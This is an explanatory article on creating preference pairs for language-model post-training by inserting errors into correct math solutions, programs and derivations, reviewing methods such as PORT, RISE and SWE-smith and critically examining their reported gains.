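# Building preference pairs by corrupting correct answers in mathematics, code and reasoning

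## What is a preference pair, and why corrupt a correct answer to make one?

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further to shape how it answers questions. This later training is called post-training, and it often uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (the "chosen" answer) and one as worse (the "rejected" answer). In early work, people usually read both answers and picked the better one. For a math problem or a computer program, a developer who already has a correct solution can make a pair with less work by putting an error into a copy, then using the original as the chosen answer and the damaged copy as the rejected one.

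A short word problem shows how this works. A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 24 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill?

1. 5 × 12 = 60 rolls baked.
2. 60 − 24 = 36 rolls left.
3. 36 ÷ 4 = 9 bags.

A developer can corrupt the solution by changing one digit in the second step, so that it reads 60 − 24 = 32. The developer can make a pair from this step alone, with the problem plus step 1 as the prompt, the true step 2 as the chosen answer and the false step 2 as the rejected answer. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) built its pairs this way. To make a pair of whole solutions, the developer has to carry the error forward, so that step 3 becomes 32 ÷ 4 = 8 and the corrupted solution ends in 8 bags. If step 3 were left unchanged, the solution would contain a false equation but still end in the right answer.

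### Tasks that a program can check

The baker's problem is a verifiable task, meaning that a program, called a verifier, can check the answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two typical verifiers. The mathematics verifier tidies the format of the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer using an algebra library, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The code verifier runs the model's program on a set of test cases. Both check something narrower than correctness. The mathematics verifier does not check the steps before the final answer, and the code verifier cannot catch bugs that appear only on inputs the tests don't cover.

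Many requests have no such check. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3 used a judge, which is a second language model that reads the answer and rates its quality, in this case with a score between 0 and 1. A judge can also compare two answers or assess whether a solution is correct. Unlike an answer match, it can misread the solution.

### Learning from good answers, and from pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make each answer more probable, token by token. For the baker's problem, SFT raises the probability of writing 36 after "60 − 24 =". The wrong value 32 is not in the data, so its probability falls only because probabilities must add up to one. Lahlou and colleagues argue for adding preference pairs partly by citing earlier work in which models still gave high probability to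 undesired text after SFT.

A pair puts the wrong answer into the training data. One way to use it is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for better answers. Developers usually make one by copying a language model and replacing its last layer with a layer that outputs one number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to preferences:

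$$P(y^{+} \text{ beats } y^{-}) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the chosen answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected answer and $r(x,y)$ the reward for answer $y$. $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The left-hand side is the probability that $y^{+}$ is preferred to $y^{-}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, averaged over the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected answer's.

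The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to the baker's problem would not change the result. A reward model trained this way therefore learns to rank answers to the same prompt, but the training does not set a score above which an answer counts as correct.

### Direct preference optimization

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

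The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to make the expected reward as high as possible while charging a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, usually as it stood after SFT. A positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this goal, written $\pi^{*}$, has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

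In words, it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

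The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that depends on nothing but the probabilities of the two answers under two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y^{+}) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y^{-})\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

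$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose after some training the model gives the true second step of the baker's solution twice its original probability, and the corrupted step half its original probability. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value Lahlou and colleagues used, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.2 \times (\log 2 + \log 2)$, or about 0.28, and the loss falls to 0.56. The size of each update also depends on how badly the model currently orders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this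 weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The main alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no pairs. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named the method in *Tülu 3* (2024). Andrej Karpathy's teaching project nanochat is a very small example. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), its optional reinforcement learning stage extracts the final number from each answer to a school mathematics problem and compares it with the known result.

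Most current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same problem. In the Olmo 3 version, the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If six of eight attempts at the baker's problem reach the correct answer, 9 bags, the average reward is 0.75, so a correct attempt gets +0.25 and a wrong one gets −0.75. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a fix for the case where all eight fail.

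### Where the rejected answer comes from

A rejected answer can come from a human comparison, a model's failed attempt or a corrupted correct answer. In the standard human procedure, a model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect these comparisons because, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer. But a person has to read every pair, and the developer doesn't control what is wrong with the losing answer, which may contain no error at all. The labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues report that accuracy on two widely used sets of human comparisons has a ceiling of between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagree with each other. The reward also combines correctness with other qualities in a single number, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture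 8* lists honesty, tone, format and length among them.

On a verifiable task, the developer can use a program instead of a human reader to judge answers. *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO and synthetic data* (2025), a tutorial, drew four solutions to each of 5,000 mathematics problems from the model being trained and sorted them with a simple answer check. A pair needs one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, so the script skipped every problem where all four were right or all four were wrong. This left about 1,900 pairs, so more than 3,000 problems gave none. The method takes computing time but no human labour. Its main advantage, according to the tutorial, is that the errors are ones the model actually makes.

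However, the developer doesn't control what those errors are. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) objects that sorting by the final answer treats a formatting slip and a deeply flawed argument as the same thing. The label also depends on the verifier, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can end up as rejected, and a lucky answer reached by bad reasoning can end up as chosen. Some developers skip the check. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. This takes little work, but it relies on the larger model being better on average, and the smaller model may well be right on any given problem.

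Corruption takes even less work once a correct solution exists. Lahlou and colleagues started from 7,473 school problems whose worked solutions contain 34,197 steps. A short program can turn any step containing a digit into one or more pairs, without further annotation or running a model. This works even if the model being trained always or never solves the problem, cases in which sampling yields no pair. The developer also chooses the location and type of error. Everything else in the two answers can stay the same, so length, tone and layout give no clue to which is better.

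The label is usually correct as well, since the original was correct and the edit usually makes it false. But some edits change a digit without changing the mathematics, such as replacing the 2 in the heading "Step 2" with a 7. Lahlou and colleagues redrew the digits until the new step differed from the original, which does not guarantee that the new step is wrong. The larger doubt is whether the errors are realistic. The same researchers wanted rejected steps that were almost correct, or that contained mistakes a person or a model might make, reasoning that random text would be wrong but would teach the model nothing. A capable model will rarely write 60 − 24 = 32, and it is not obvious that training it to avoid this error helps with the mistakes it does make.

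### Training the model that answers, and the model that scores

The same pair can train either a model that answers problems or one that scores answers. DPO trains the answering model, whose success is measured by how many more problems it solves. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model, whose success is measured by how correctly it ranks answers from people or other models. Pairs can also train a judge or a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. In the baker's problem, the answering model has to write 36, while the scoring model has to detect the incorrect 32 in a solution it didn't write.

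Di and colleagues used preference pairs to train both a reward model and the models that answer questions. They first trained the reward model on correct and incorrect solutions, and it scored the correct one higher in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs. They then used its scores to help train a generator of convincing wrong solutions, and used those solutions as the rejected answers when training the answering models with DPO.

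DPO blurs the distinction somewhat, because the ratio in its loss can serve as a reward, scoring an answer by how much more probable training has made it. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues tested DPO-trained models as reward models and found that they generalised poorly to established sets of human comparisons, and that their results varied more than those of models trained specifically to be reward models. An improvement in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it has become better at scoring them.

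### Pair-based training in 2026

RLVR is now the main way to train models to reason, and developers mostly use preference pairs before or after it. Ettinger and colleagues observe in *Olmo 3* that most recent projects on reasoning models had left out preference training, and they add DPO between SFT and RLVR. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added instead, and 74.1 with both, though each figure comes from a single run. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) use the same order in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. Others use pairs after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a final round of DPO to improve conversation, with a reward model scoring the answers, and Di and colleagues report an average gain of 2.03% on mathematics and science benchmarks for a model that had already been through reinforcement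 learning. Neither Olmo 3 nor Di and colleagues made their rejected answers by editing correct ones, so these results support training on pairs in general more than they support corruption.

Pairs also appeal to developers with little computing power. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, testing a full range of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took roughly five days, and the extended run took another 21 days on 224 processors. The tutorial's DPO run took about an hour on a single processor. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a small model specialised in statistics, tried GRPO before moving to DPO, which avoids the more complicated setup of reinforcement learning.

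## How are correct mathematical solutions corrupted, and what did training on them gain?

To corrupt a solution, a developer must choose what to change and ensure that the change produces an error. PORT makes the choice at random. RISE, which Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, prompts the model being trained to insert a particular kind of mistake into its own correct solutions. Both methods were tested on mathematics problems, with models released in 2023 and 2024.

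### Replacing digits at random

Lahlou and colleagues took their school math problems from the GSM8K training set. Their program replaces each digit in a step with a random one and leaves the other characters unchanged. In the paper's example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The program turns the step 48/2 = 24 into 32/4 = 19 and the step 48+24 = 72 into 25+98 = 12, and it changes the final answer from 72 to 13. Each corrupted step goes into a separate pair, and the program drops steps that contain no digits.

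These errors are cruder than the single changed digit in 60 − 24 = 32. The program would redraw all six digits of the baker's second step, which might become 17 − 83 = 52. For most steps, checking that the text has changed is enough. The six digits in the baker's subtraction can be filled in a million ways, and only 5,050 of them, about 0.5%, give a true equation. Most of those would still be wrong as the next step, because their numbers are unrelated to the rolls.

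The researchers first fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps for three passes through the data, then ran DPO for one pass through the pairs. Both stages used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The main test was the separate test part of GSM8K. AQuA has harder algebra questions with five options each, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice questions in school science. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

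| Training of Falcon2-11B | GSM8K (1,319 questions) | AQuA (254) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| SFT on correct steps | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| SFT, then DPO, one corruption per step | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| SFT, then DPO, three corruptions per step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains, which look larger than the percentage-point differences in the table. The 8.47% gain on GSM8K is a rise from 54.66% to 59.29%, or 4.63 percentage points, of which SFT alone contributed 0.77. The 18.73% gain on AQuA is a rise from 31.50% to 37.40%, or 5.90 points, in a separate experiment that built the pairs from AQuA's own training questions.

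Training on the corrupted pairs raised the GSM8K score 3.48 points above SFT. Tripling the number of corruptions added another 0.38 points, or five questions. A second model, Mistral-7B, gained about as much over SFT. It scored 38.51 before training, 39.12 after SFT and 42.68 after DPO.

The format of the pairs also affected accuracy. When Lahlou and colleagues extended both answers to the end of the solution, leaving the steps after the corrupted one unchanged, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.29 points. Putting three worked examples before every training prompt lowered the DPO model's accuracy much more, to 50.11, which was below that of the untrained model.

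### How much of the gain could be chance?

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which for a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a model's score is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on AQuA. The errors combine when two models are compared, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on AQuA. Researchers commonly treat a difference as real only if it is at least two standard errors.

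The gain on AQuA is far from statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 31.50% to 35.04%, which means 89 correct answers instead of 80, a difference of less than one standard error. Training on AQuA's own questions raised the total to 95, still only 1.4 standard errors above the starting point.

On GSM8K the model answered 777 questions correctly after DPO and 731 after SFT. The difference of 46 is 1.8 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A better test would count only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 264 of these, a fifth of the test, a net gain of 46 would be 2.8 standard errors. Lahlou and colleagues report only the totals, so the actual number of these questions is unknown.

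The researchers also introduced a bias in the other direction by choosing the DPO learning rate, the number of passes and $\beta$ according to accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, which favours the settings they reported. The paper gives two scores for what appears to be the same DPO setup, 58.91 in the main results and 58.30 in an appendix, a gap of eight questions. The similar gain on Mistral-7B makes it less likely that the whole effect is luck. A real improvement of a few points on GSM8K seems the most plausible explanation.

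There is weaker evidence that the training helped on other kinds of task. Lahlou and colleagues report a 12% relative gain on LastLetterConcat, a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The score rose 2 percentage points, from 16.67% to 18.67%. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 500. Both fit a 150-question test with 25 and 28 correct answers, in which case the gain would be three questions. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained with one corruption per step got one fewer question right than the untrained model.

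The evidence of transfer from AQuA to GSM8K is more convincing. Falcon2-11B scored 54.89 on GSM8K after SFT on AQuA's solutions, and DPO with corrupted AQuA steps raised this to 57.70, a gain of 37 questions. However, both datasets contain word problems, so they are similar.

The paper also argues that SFT overfits, fitting the training problems at the expense of others, and that DPO doesn't. The AQuA score dropped by two questions after SFT. After one pass through the SFT data instead of three, the score was 33.46, four questions below the DPO result, so the number of passes may explain much of the difference between SFT and DPO.

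### A small model's mistakes, and other losses

Lahlou and colleagues also tried generating the rejected step with a weaker language model, giving it the problem and the true earlier steps and asking for the next one. But a weak model's next step is often correct. In the Natalia example, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote that she sold 48 clips in April and half as many, 24, in May, a correct step that was used as the rejected one in the pair.

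To get around this, the researchers also randomised the digits in the weak model's steps. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 54.51 to 56.10 when the steps came from Llama-7B. Randomised steps from the smaller Gemma-2B gave 53.68, which was below the untrained model's accuracy, and using three of them per correct step gave 51.40. Mixing Llama-7B's randomised steps with ordinary digit corruption gave 56.55. None of these reached the 58.91 achieved by corrupting the correct steps directly.

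These results do not show that planted errors beat natural ones. Randomising the digits destroys the weak model's own numerical mistakes, leaving mostly a difference in wording between a textbook solution and a small model's attempt. A model trained with DPO can learn that difference without learning any arithmetic. The steps that kept their original digits were a mixture of right and wrong answers.

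The choice of training method made a difference of similar size. On the same digit-corrupted pairs, the researchers compared DPO with three alternatives:

- IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, scored 56.40 on GSM8K.
- ORPO, which merges SFT and preference training into one stage, scored 55.42.
- KTO, which treats each answer separately as good or bad, scored 54.59.

DPO's lead over IPO is 1.3 standard errors, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. ORPO did best at a learning rate 800 times smaller than DPO's, which suggests it worked best when it barely changed the model.

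### Asking the model to edit its own steps

Lahlou and colleagues suggested, as future work, having a language model edit a correct step to make it wrong. RISE does this, and trains the same model that edits the steps. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a model can find the places in its own solutions where it is likely to make mistakes.

The procedure starts with about 9,000 problems, more than half of them from AQuA. The model writes five solutions to each problem. One correct and one incorrect solution, identified by matching answers, form an ordinary sampled pair. The model then edits the correct solution one step at a time. Each editing prompt contains the problem, the solution, the current step, an instruction to introduce one type of error and, usually, an instruction not to mention the mistake. Each edit changes around ten tokens by replacing, swapping or deleting text.

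Xu and colleagues took their five error types from mistakes in their models' solutions. The table applies each type to the baker's second step. GPT-4o classified the errors that two models made on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, and the percentages show how often each type occurred.

| Error type | 60 − 24 = 36 becomes | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 60 − 24 = 34 | 33.5% | 27.0% |
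| Wrong number or symbol substituted | 60 − 12 = 48 | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Missing term | 60 = 60 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| Wrong order | 24 − 60 = −36 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Wrong operation sign | 60 + 24 = 84 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | | 29.0% | 33.6% |

A filter then discards edits that changed the text too much. It measures the change by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Across the four thresholds the researchers tried, accuracy on MATH varied only between 59.3 and 59.9.

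The filter keeps the two steps similar, but the procedure does not check that the edited step is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a mathematical solution. One exception is swapping 5 and 12 in 5 × 12 = 60, which gives 12 × 5 = 60, a true step that would be marked as rejected. The paper does not report how often this happened.

The training data combined each sampled pair with one edited pair for the Qwen2 models and three for the Llama models. Training used DPO with an extra term that stops the probability of the correct answer from falling.

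### What RISE gained, and where the gain came from

Qwen2-7B improved the most, from 52.2 to 59.9 on MATH. The abstract gives this gain as 7.9 points, but the scores differ by 7.7. The standard error of a difference on this test is about 1 point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Qwen2-7B also gained 3.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on AQuA. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.7 on MATH, 3.9 on GSM8K and 5.5 on AQuA.

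RISE combines several ingredients, though, and the edited pairs are only one of them. The researchers removed the ingredients in turn, and also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the same correct solutions without any rejected answers:

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | – | – |
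| Sampled pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both kinds of pair | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Adding pairs with planted errors to the sampled pairs raised Qwen2-7B's score on MATH by 1.7 points and Llama's by 1.1, each between one and two standard errors. Training on the pairs with planted errors alone worked about as well as training on the sampled pairs alone, which is a point in favour of corruption. But the errors were planted in sampled solutions whose final answers matched the reference, so this experiment still needed sampling to obtain the correct half of each pair.

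SFT, trained only on correct solutions, came within 0.8 points of full RISE on MATH, so most of the gain on that test was available without wrong answers. But SFT on mathematics damaged performance on other tasks, while RISE did not. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, Qwen2-7B scored 43.9 before training, 31.1 after SFT and 47.5 after RISE. On a set of logic puzzles, the scores were 21.5, 12.5 and 23.2. One possible reason is that DPO measures every change against the reference model, while SFT has nothing to keep the model near its starting point.

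Xu and colleagues also applied RISE directly to programming, using problems from LeetCode. It scored 47.6 on HumanEval and DPO with sampled pairs alone scored 46.3, a difference of two problems.

### Did the type of error matter?

RISE is based on the idea that the planted errors should match the ones the model makes. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each of Qwen2-7B's failed solutions to MATH problems. They checked 50 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 46. Before training, about three quarters of the errors belonged to the five types. DPO on sampled pairs made these errors less common, and RISE reduced them further. Substitution errors and missing terms became rarer only with RISE. Other errors, mostly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more common with both methods.

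These counts fit the theory, but the accuracy figures give it little support. Choosing the errors carefully seems to have made almost no difference. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the five specific instructions with a general request to introduce any error, and the model scored 59.7 on MATH, against 59.9 with the specific instructions, a difference of about ten questions out of 5,000. Mixing error types may help a little, since concentrating on one type gave scores between 58.6 and 59.0.

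Corrupting each correct solution in several ways did not help much either. Qwen2-7B did best with a single edited pair per problem and got worse with more, while Llama-3.1-8B, whose solutions have about three more steps, did best with three. Drawing more solutions per problem also lowered accuracy. It added problems to the training set, because the model eventually produced both a right and a wrong answer to each of them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model nearly always or nearly never solved these added problems. If so, corruption's ability to make pairs from such problems is less of an advantage than it first appears.

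It is less clear how serious the errors should be. RISE keeps its edits small, and loosening the limit on their size lowered its GSM8K score by 0.7 points. *SeaPO* (2025), which also uses language models to inject errors, compared several levels of severity and found that "Major" errors worked best. It concluded that rejected answers need recognisable errors. The two results are compatible, since a small edit can be a serious mistake. For example, changing one digit in the baker's second step spoils the whole solution. The nonsense equations in PORT are also easy to recognise, and training on them still helped.

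### Larger and newer models

The gains were smaller for larger models. On MATH, Qwen2-72B rose from 68.8 to 69.8 and Llama-3.1-70B from 65.0 to 66.4. On GSM8K, they gained 0.9 and 0.3 points respectively. Step-DPO, an earlier method that relies on GPT-4 to annotate its pairs, did worse than RISE on MATH with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model but slightly better with the 72-billion-parameter one, scoring 70.8.

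Results on harder competition problems were mixed. Qwen2-72B gained 3.7 points on Odyssey-MATH, a set of 387 problems, while Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.4. Neither model improved on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. Xu and colleagues explain that the failures there did not come from small slips, the only kind of error RISE targets.

Smaller models of a later generation also gained little. Ministral-8B went from 53.62 to 54.86 on MATH. Qwen2.5-7B, released a few months after Qwen2-7B, already scored 74.36 before training. DPO on sampled pairs raised its score to 75.00 and RISE raised it to 75.06, so the planted errors added three correct answers out of 5,000 questions.

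## How are correct programs and logical derivations corrupted, and how is the result checked?

Neither PORT nor RISE checked that an edited step was wrong. A developer can check a corrupted program by running it and the original on the same tests and comparing the results. Software can check a logical derivation by testing whether each step follows from the ones before it. Both checks have gaps that let false labels into the training data.

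### One function and three edits

This Python function returns the largest number in a list. It takes the first number as the best so far, then goes through the rest and replaces the best whenever it finds a larger one.

```python
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values[1:]:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

Python counts positions from 0, so `values[1:]` means everything from the second number onwards. Suppose the developer has two tests: the function must return 9 for the list [3, 4, 9] and 5 for the list [5]. Software engineers call a small rule-based edit a mutation, and the edited program a mutant. Here are three mutations:

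| Mutation | Result for [3, 4, 9] | Result for [5] | Does a test fail? | Is the mutant wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v > best` becomes `v < best` | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| `values[1:]` becomes `values[2:]` | 9 | 5 | No | Yes |
| `v > best` becomes `v >= best` | 9 | 5 | No | No |

The flipped comparison returns the smallest number, and the first test catches it. The shifted index makes the function skip the second number. This is a real bug, but both tests pass because neither list has its largest number in second place. A third test with [3, 9, 4] would catch it, since the mutant returns 4.

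No test can catch the third mutation. With `>=`, the function also replaces the best number with an equal one, which makes no difference for a list of whole numbers. A mutated program that behaves the same as the original is called an equivalent mutant. Using one as the rejected answer labels a correct program as wrong. DPO would then make one correct program less probable relative to another. A reward model could fit the pair only by learning something unrelated to correctness, such as a general preference for `>` over `>=`.

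When a mutant passes every test, the developer can't tell whether it is harmless or has a bug that the tests miss. No program can settle this in general, because whether two arbitrary programs behave identically is undecidable. Discarding every mutant that passes removes the false labels, but it also removes bugs like the shifted index and leaves mostly errors that are easy to expose.

### Planting bugs in real software

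In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) measured how often different kinds of edit produce a detectable bug. They planted 50,137 bugs in 128 open-source Python projects to create repair tasks for agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Each task contains a working and a broken version of the same code, so a developer could also turn it into a preference pair.

The researchers first set up each project so that its tests would run, and checked that more than 80% of them passed. They then edited the code in five ways:

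- **Rule-based mutation.** A program converts a function into a syntax tree, a structured form that separates its loops, conditions and expressions. It changes the tree and converts it back to text. The 13 types of change include adding 1 to a constant, swapping an operator, exchanging the two branches of a condition and deleting a loop.
- **Asking for a bug.** A language model, o3-mini, rewrites a working function so that it contains a subtle logical error. The prompt suggests three kinds of error, drawn at random from a longer list, and rules out syntax errors.
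- **Rewriting from scratch.** The model sees a function's name, inputs and description, but not its code, and tries to write it correctly. Any bugs are natural errors.
- **Undoing a past change.** A pull request is a set of changes that someone proposes to a project, often to fix a bug. Reversing an old one brings the bug back. Automatic reversal usually failed because the surrounding code had since moved, so a language model rewrote the affected files.
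- **Combining bugs.** A program merges several bugs that have already made tests fail.

The researchers kept an edit only if it made at least one passing test fail. They also discarded edits that made the tests run for more than two minutes.

| Method | Edits that broke a test | Bugs kept | Median lines changed | Repair score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mutation | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 | 8.6% |
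| Asking for a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 | 5.7% |
| Rewriting from scratch | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 | 8.8% |
| Undoing a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 | 9.2% |
| Combining bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 | – |

About 60% of the rule-based mutations broke no test. Yang and colleagues say this happened because tests were missing or the edits were harmless, but they do not report how common each reason was. A developer who skipped the tests and used every mutant as a rejected answer could therefore mislabel up to about 60% of the pairs. Asking a language model for a bug worked more often, but 44% of those edits also broke no test.

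The last column shows how useful the bugs were as repair exercises. For each method, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix 1,000 bugs, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 of the successful repairs. They measured how many of the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark the model resolved. Three of the methods scored too close together to rank, given the reported margins of 1.7 to 1.8 points. Rule-based mutations, which cost almost nothing, did about as well as reversed pull requests, while bugs written on request did worse. Because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on repairs, it doesn't show which bugs make the best rejected answers.

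The reversed changes were close to the originals. When the researchers tried to recreate 100 known bugs in Django, a web framework, they succeeded with 92, and 84 of these broke exactly the same tests as the original bugs. Later projects tried other ways to make bugs realistic. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), BugPilot asks an agent to add a feature to a project and keeps the bugs it introduces by accident. SWE-at-Scale learns patterns from past bug fixes and applies them to new code.

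### A public dataset of corrupted programs

Code-Preference-Pairs is a public dataset that pairs working programs with buggy ones. According to *RM-R1* (2025), it was built by prompting a language model with original code, introducing deliberate bugs and then editing the examples, which included swapping broken and corrected versions and removing comments about the errors. With those comments left in, a reward model could identify the rejected program by reading a note about its bug. Language models often write such notes, and Yang and colleagues found that o3-mini tended to add them unless the prompt explicitly forbade it.

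Papers disagree about who made the dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) credits Vezora, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and dates the dataset to 2024. *CAMEL* (2026) credits Mejia-Petit, also in 2024. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Lai and colleagues, which must be a mistake because the RM-R1 project had already trained on 8,000 of the pairs in 2025.

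Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train the same models on five public datasets, with constant settings. The table shows the results for Code-Preference-Pairs. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to each HumanEval problem. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 57.93 | 70.68 | 72.66 | 84.54 |
| HumanEval+ | 43.29 | 50.61 | 55.85 | 65.49 |
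| ARC-Challenge | 54.95 | 45.05 | 59.22 | 59.56 |
| HellaSwag | 60.41 | 53.38 | 60.85 | 61.22 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.09 | 50.16 | 56.55 | 58.11 |

Both models improved more on the two programming tests with this dataset than with any of the other four. The gains were smaller on HumanEval+, which suggests that some of the newly successful programs passed the basic tests but still had bugs. Llama's losses on other tasks cancelled out almost all of its gain. The experiment doesn't show how much the planted bugs contributed, because the researchers did not train a model on the working programs alone.

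To check the labels, Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. The scores matched the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs than in the other four datasets, where they matched in only 70 to 80% of pairs. But they also found pairs in which the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one merely had more comments. The label in such a pair doesn't reflect a difference in correctness, and a model trained on it could learn to prefer comments instead of correct code. A reward model that scores commented code higher would confirm the label, whereas running both programs would show that neither is broken.

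### Secure and insecure versions of the same program

Ordinary tests rarely reveal security flaws. Suppose a program looks up a customer by pasting the name someone types into a database command. An attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command. A safer version passes the name separately from the command, but both versions would pass a test suite that uses only normal names.

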